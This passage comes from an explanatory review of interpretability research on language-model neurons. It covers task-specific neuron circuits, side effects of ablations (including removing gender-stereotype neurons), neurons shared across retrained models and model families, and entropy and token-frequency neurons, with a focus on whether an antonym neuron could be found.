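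The choice of attribution method also affects which neurons a study finds. For the same task, only about 16% of the neurons selected by either integrated gradients or RelP were selected by both. A neuron that both methods select is therefore a better candidate than one that only one method selects.

### Side effects on other tasks

To test whether the circuits were specific to their tasks, Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy each task lost when they zeroed its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. For example, if zeroing the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 50 points and zeroing the other circuits reduced it by 10 points on average, the gap would be 40 points. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

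| Units | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| MLP layers and attention heads | 0.7 | 5.4 |

Zeroing the layers and heads for one task therefore damaged the other tasks almost as much as the intended one, while zeroing its neurons mostly damaged the intended task. SAE features were no more specific than neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani compared them. The neuron results are good evidence that intervening on neurons can be selective, at least between tasks as different as addition and answering science questions. The two sets of science questions were the only pair of tasks whose neuron circuits overlapped substantially. Antonyms and synonyms are also closely related tasks, so changing the neurons for one may well affect the other.

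The task with Mary and John was an exception because zeroing its neuron circuit did not change the model's accuracy. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had traced this task to attention heads. The antonym task might behave similarly, since most of the 13 models in the study of antonym heads had a head that maps words to their opposites.

#### Different kinds of grammatical agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared more closely related tasks. They selected the top 1% of residual-stream units for each grammatical phenomenon, as in their ablation experiment. They then compared the sets across three kinds of agreement: between a subject and its verb, between a determiner such as "these" and its noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to. Sets for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement sets shared only 6% to 8% with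 sets for other phenomena. Random sets would share about 1%.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models, but some of the units shared between kinds of agreement may respond to any unexpected word. In another comparison, they replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentences grammatical, and looked for units that responded to the change. These units had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, only slightly below the overlap between kinds of agreement. The ablations tested each set of units only on its own phenomenon, so they don't show whether removing the units for subject-verb agreement would also damage pronoun agreement.

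When Kryvosheieva and colleagues separately searched two halves of each phenomenon's sentences, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. This is compatible with the low consistency that Li and Subramani found, because they compared individual prompts with the whole task. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared two lists that each came from 500 sentence pairs, which averages out differences between sentences. Likewise, a list of antonym neurons could be stable even if the neurons for "hot" differ greatly from those for "fast".

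Agreement units also overlapped across languages in Gemma, and they overlapped more when the languages had similar grammar. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in separately trained bilingual models.

#### Gender stereotypes and word meanings

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether removing neurons for gender stereotypes also damages knowledge of word meanings. Completing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype, while the same answer to "The sister is nice, isn't" relies on the meaning of "sister". Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to find the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B that contributed most to stereotypical answers, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero. The table shows how Llama divided its probability between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral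 answer ("they" or "person").

| Prompts | Neurons set to zero | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | None | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotype | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Word meaning | None | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Word meaning | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The ablation lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer by more than 20 percentage points, but it also lowered the probability of the correct answer to the prompts about word meaning by nearly 12. A test with only the stereotype prompts would miss this side effect and make the ablation look like a success. The side effect looks worse when only the two genders are compared. The ratio of the expected gender to the opposite one fell from about 13 to 1 to about 6 to 1 on the prompts about word meaning, and from 2.3 to 2.0 on the stereotype prompts. These ratios of average probabilities are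 only a rough guide, but they suggest that the ablation weakened the link between "sister" and "she" more than the link between "nurse" and "she". Most of the change on the stereotype prompts was a shift towards neutral answers.

Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablating neurons is an unreliable way to remove gender bias. Their results support this for neurons selected only by their contribution to stereotypes. A search that also penalised neurons for contributing to word meaning might find a more selective set, much as Chen and colleagues' correction for generally influential neurons did. An antonym study could likewise penalise neurons that also contribute to synonyms, then test the chosen neurons on synonym pairs not used in the search.

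### A neuron's index and its role

Neuron 892 in block 31 of GPT-2 Large raises the logit of "an", but the neuron with the same number in another model could have a completely different role. The order of neurons within an MLP layer is arbitrary. If P is a matrix that rearranges the coordinates of a vector, then

f(xW₁P)PᵀW₂ = f(xW₁)W₂

because f acts on each coordinate separately. Rearranging the neurons therefore changes their numbers but not the layer's output. Which neuron acquires which role depends partly on the random weights at the start of training.

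A separately trained model can have a neuron with the same role, but the original neuron's index won't help locate it. To show that such a neuron exists, researchers have to find one that is active on the same inputs and has the same effect on the output. The index remains useful if developers continue training the same weights, as they do when they turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant.

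### Retrained copies and larger models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated every neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other models. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other four models, averaged these four values, and subtracted the average highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5.

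By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal. That is about 1.3%, roughly the same share as in Pythia-160M, while the share in GPT-2 Small was 4.2%. Gurnee and colleagues had expected copies of the same model to show more similarity than models of different designs, so they took the low percentages as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. They acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary.

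The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular word or letter, others to a comma in the previous token, and others to negation, plurals or medical text. Gurnee and colleagues describe no family of antonym neurons, but their automated tests labelled tokens by properties such as spelling, grammar and topic, so they could easily have missed one. Neurons in two copies could also both signal a request for an opposite but correlate weakly over ordinary text because they otherwise respond to different things.

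#### The 2026 study of shared neurons and scale

In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues extended this work to larger models and to different model families. They matched two neurons if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron, and called the matched ones Rosetta neurons. Across pairs of families such as OPT and Qwen2.5, the number of shared neurons R grew with the average number of neurons N according to

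R = cN^α

where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the shared proportion falls by 60%. The same pattern appeared between two copies of Pythia trained from different random weights:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Shared neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
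| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but they had too few models to tell. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of universal neurons rises with model size, while their share of all neurons falls. The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable. The share is 5.3% in Pythia-410M and 1.3% in GPT-2 Medium, although both models have the same number of neurons. Part of this difference probably comes from the matching rule, since Dravid and colleagues compared only two copies and set no minimum correlation. The same procedure found only 106 matches in Pythia-410M before training, so few of their matches are due to chance.

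The study also suggests that shared neurons are unusually important. When Dravid and colleagues zeroed 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in GPT-2, the model's predictions became much worse than when they zeroed the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. But this experiment tested only one small model and doesn't show that matched neurons have the same effect in both models. Two neurons can be active on the same text but add different vectors to the residual stream. Researchers would have to intervene on both neurons and compare the results to show that they play the same role.

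Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model in which features compete for neurons. They rank the features from most to least important and assume that the importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. If s(r) measures how clearly a single neuron isolates that feature, the network maximises

∑ r^(−β) log(1 + s(r))

while the total of s(r) can grow only in proportion to N. The logarithm means that isolating a feature even more clearly brings diminishing returns. The best solution is

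s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for the rest. For large networks, the total of s(r) is roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of features isolated clearly enough to match across models grows at the same rate.

The theoretical model assumes that β is greater than 1, which already guarantees that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, so the observed growth is weak support for it. A better test is its prediction that shared neurons become more selective in larger networks. In three language model families, the static scores of shared neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens as the models grew, while those of other neurons hardly changed. If the theoretical model is right, a small network may have no clear antonym neuron because requests for opposites are not important enough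 to have their own neuron, but a larger network might have one.

### Entropy neurons in several model families

Neurons that control how confident a prediction is provide the best evidence that a neuron's role can recur across model families. These neurons affect the prediction's entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Gurnee and colleagues found one of these entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, with a large output vector but almost no direct effect on the logits. When they set its activation to higher values, entropy rose sharply but the correct token's rank hardly changed.

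Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that these neurons act through the final normalisation step. Let r be the rest of the final residual stream, a the neuron's activation and w its output vector. An entropy neuron's w has a dot product close to zero with the vector u for every token. If w is also perpendicular to r, and one leaves out the learned rescaling, the logit of a token is

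√d × (u · r) / √(‖r‖² + a²‖w‖²)

The activation appears only in the denominator, so raising it shrinks every logit by the same factor. In an invented example, r has length 10 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5. The total length becomes 12.5, which multiplies every logit by 0.8. If "cold" led "hot" by 3.0, its lead falls to 2.4, and its odds fall from about 20 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The prediction becomes less confident, but "cold" stays ahead however large the activation becomes.

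This is possible because some directions in the residual stream have very little effect on any logit at the model's output step. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this, and the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied there wrote almost entirely to them.

To test whether entropy neurons control a model's confidence through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, first letting the normalisation factor change and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They obtained broadly consistent results in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations, because they intervened on the neurons in each model and tested how the effect reached the output.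 But controlling confidence this way may be unusually easy for different models to learn because it doesn't depend on the meaning of any word, so an antonym neuron's role may be less likely to recur across models.

Later work supports the result. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the average prediction error by only 0.1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions mostly share the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence, which is too strong, because post-training could change how active the neurons are without changing their output weights.

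Entropy neurons may also have a more specific role in handling repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice, one entropy neuron made the model less confident during the repetition. Capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence of the passage reduced entropy by up to 70%. Attention heads that copy repeated text helped to activate the neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons help to regulate copying.

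#### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M and 1B and in GPT-2 Small. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text, so unlike entropy neurons, they change the logits of common and rare words by different amounts. One neuron in Pythia 410M promoted rare words, which brought the model's predictions closer to the actual frequencies because the model would otherwise have favoured common words too much.

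Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons could both be mistaken for antonym neurons. Strongly activating an entropy neuron reduces the lead of "cold" over "hot", but it also reduces the gaps between unrelated words by the same proportion. An experimenter can detect this by measuring those gaps or by holding the normalisation factor fixed. A token-frequency neuron would change the lead of a common answer over a rare alternative, so it helps to compare words that are about equally common.

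### Models the evidence covers

Most of the interventions used fairly small open models, and the evidence from larger ones consists mainly of correlations.

| Finding | Models | Parameters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons specific to a task but inconsistent across prompts | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | 2–4 billion | Ablation |
| Shared agreement units | Seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3 and Mistral | 1.5–7.2 billion | Overlap between sets of units |
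| Side effects of removing gender stereotypes | Llama 3.1, OLMo | 7–8 billion | Ablation |
| Neurons that recur in retrained copies | GPT-2, Pythia | 14–410 million | Correlation |
| Neurons that recur across families | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 | About 100 million to 30 billion | Correlation, plus ablation in Pythia-160M |
| Entropy neurons | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 2 | Up to 7 billion | Ablation |
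| Token-frequency neurons | GPT-2, Pythia | Up to 1 billion | Ablation |

Results can differ a lot even between models of similar size. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units for each grammatical phenomenon, average accuracy fell by 20.9 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The relations that affected one another also differed between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. A researcher who finds an antonym neuron in one model therefore needs to repeat the search and the intervention in others.

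Outsiders can't read or change the activations of a closed model, whose developer does not release its weights. They can ask the model for the opposite of "hot" and sometimes see the probabilities of the most likely answers. Only the developer, or someone with similar access, can check whether a neuron found in an open model has a counterpart in a closed one. Anthropic's researchers had such access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they could test its features for antonyms. If both models answer "cold", that doesn't show that the neuron has a counterpart, because the models could produce the same answer in different ways.
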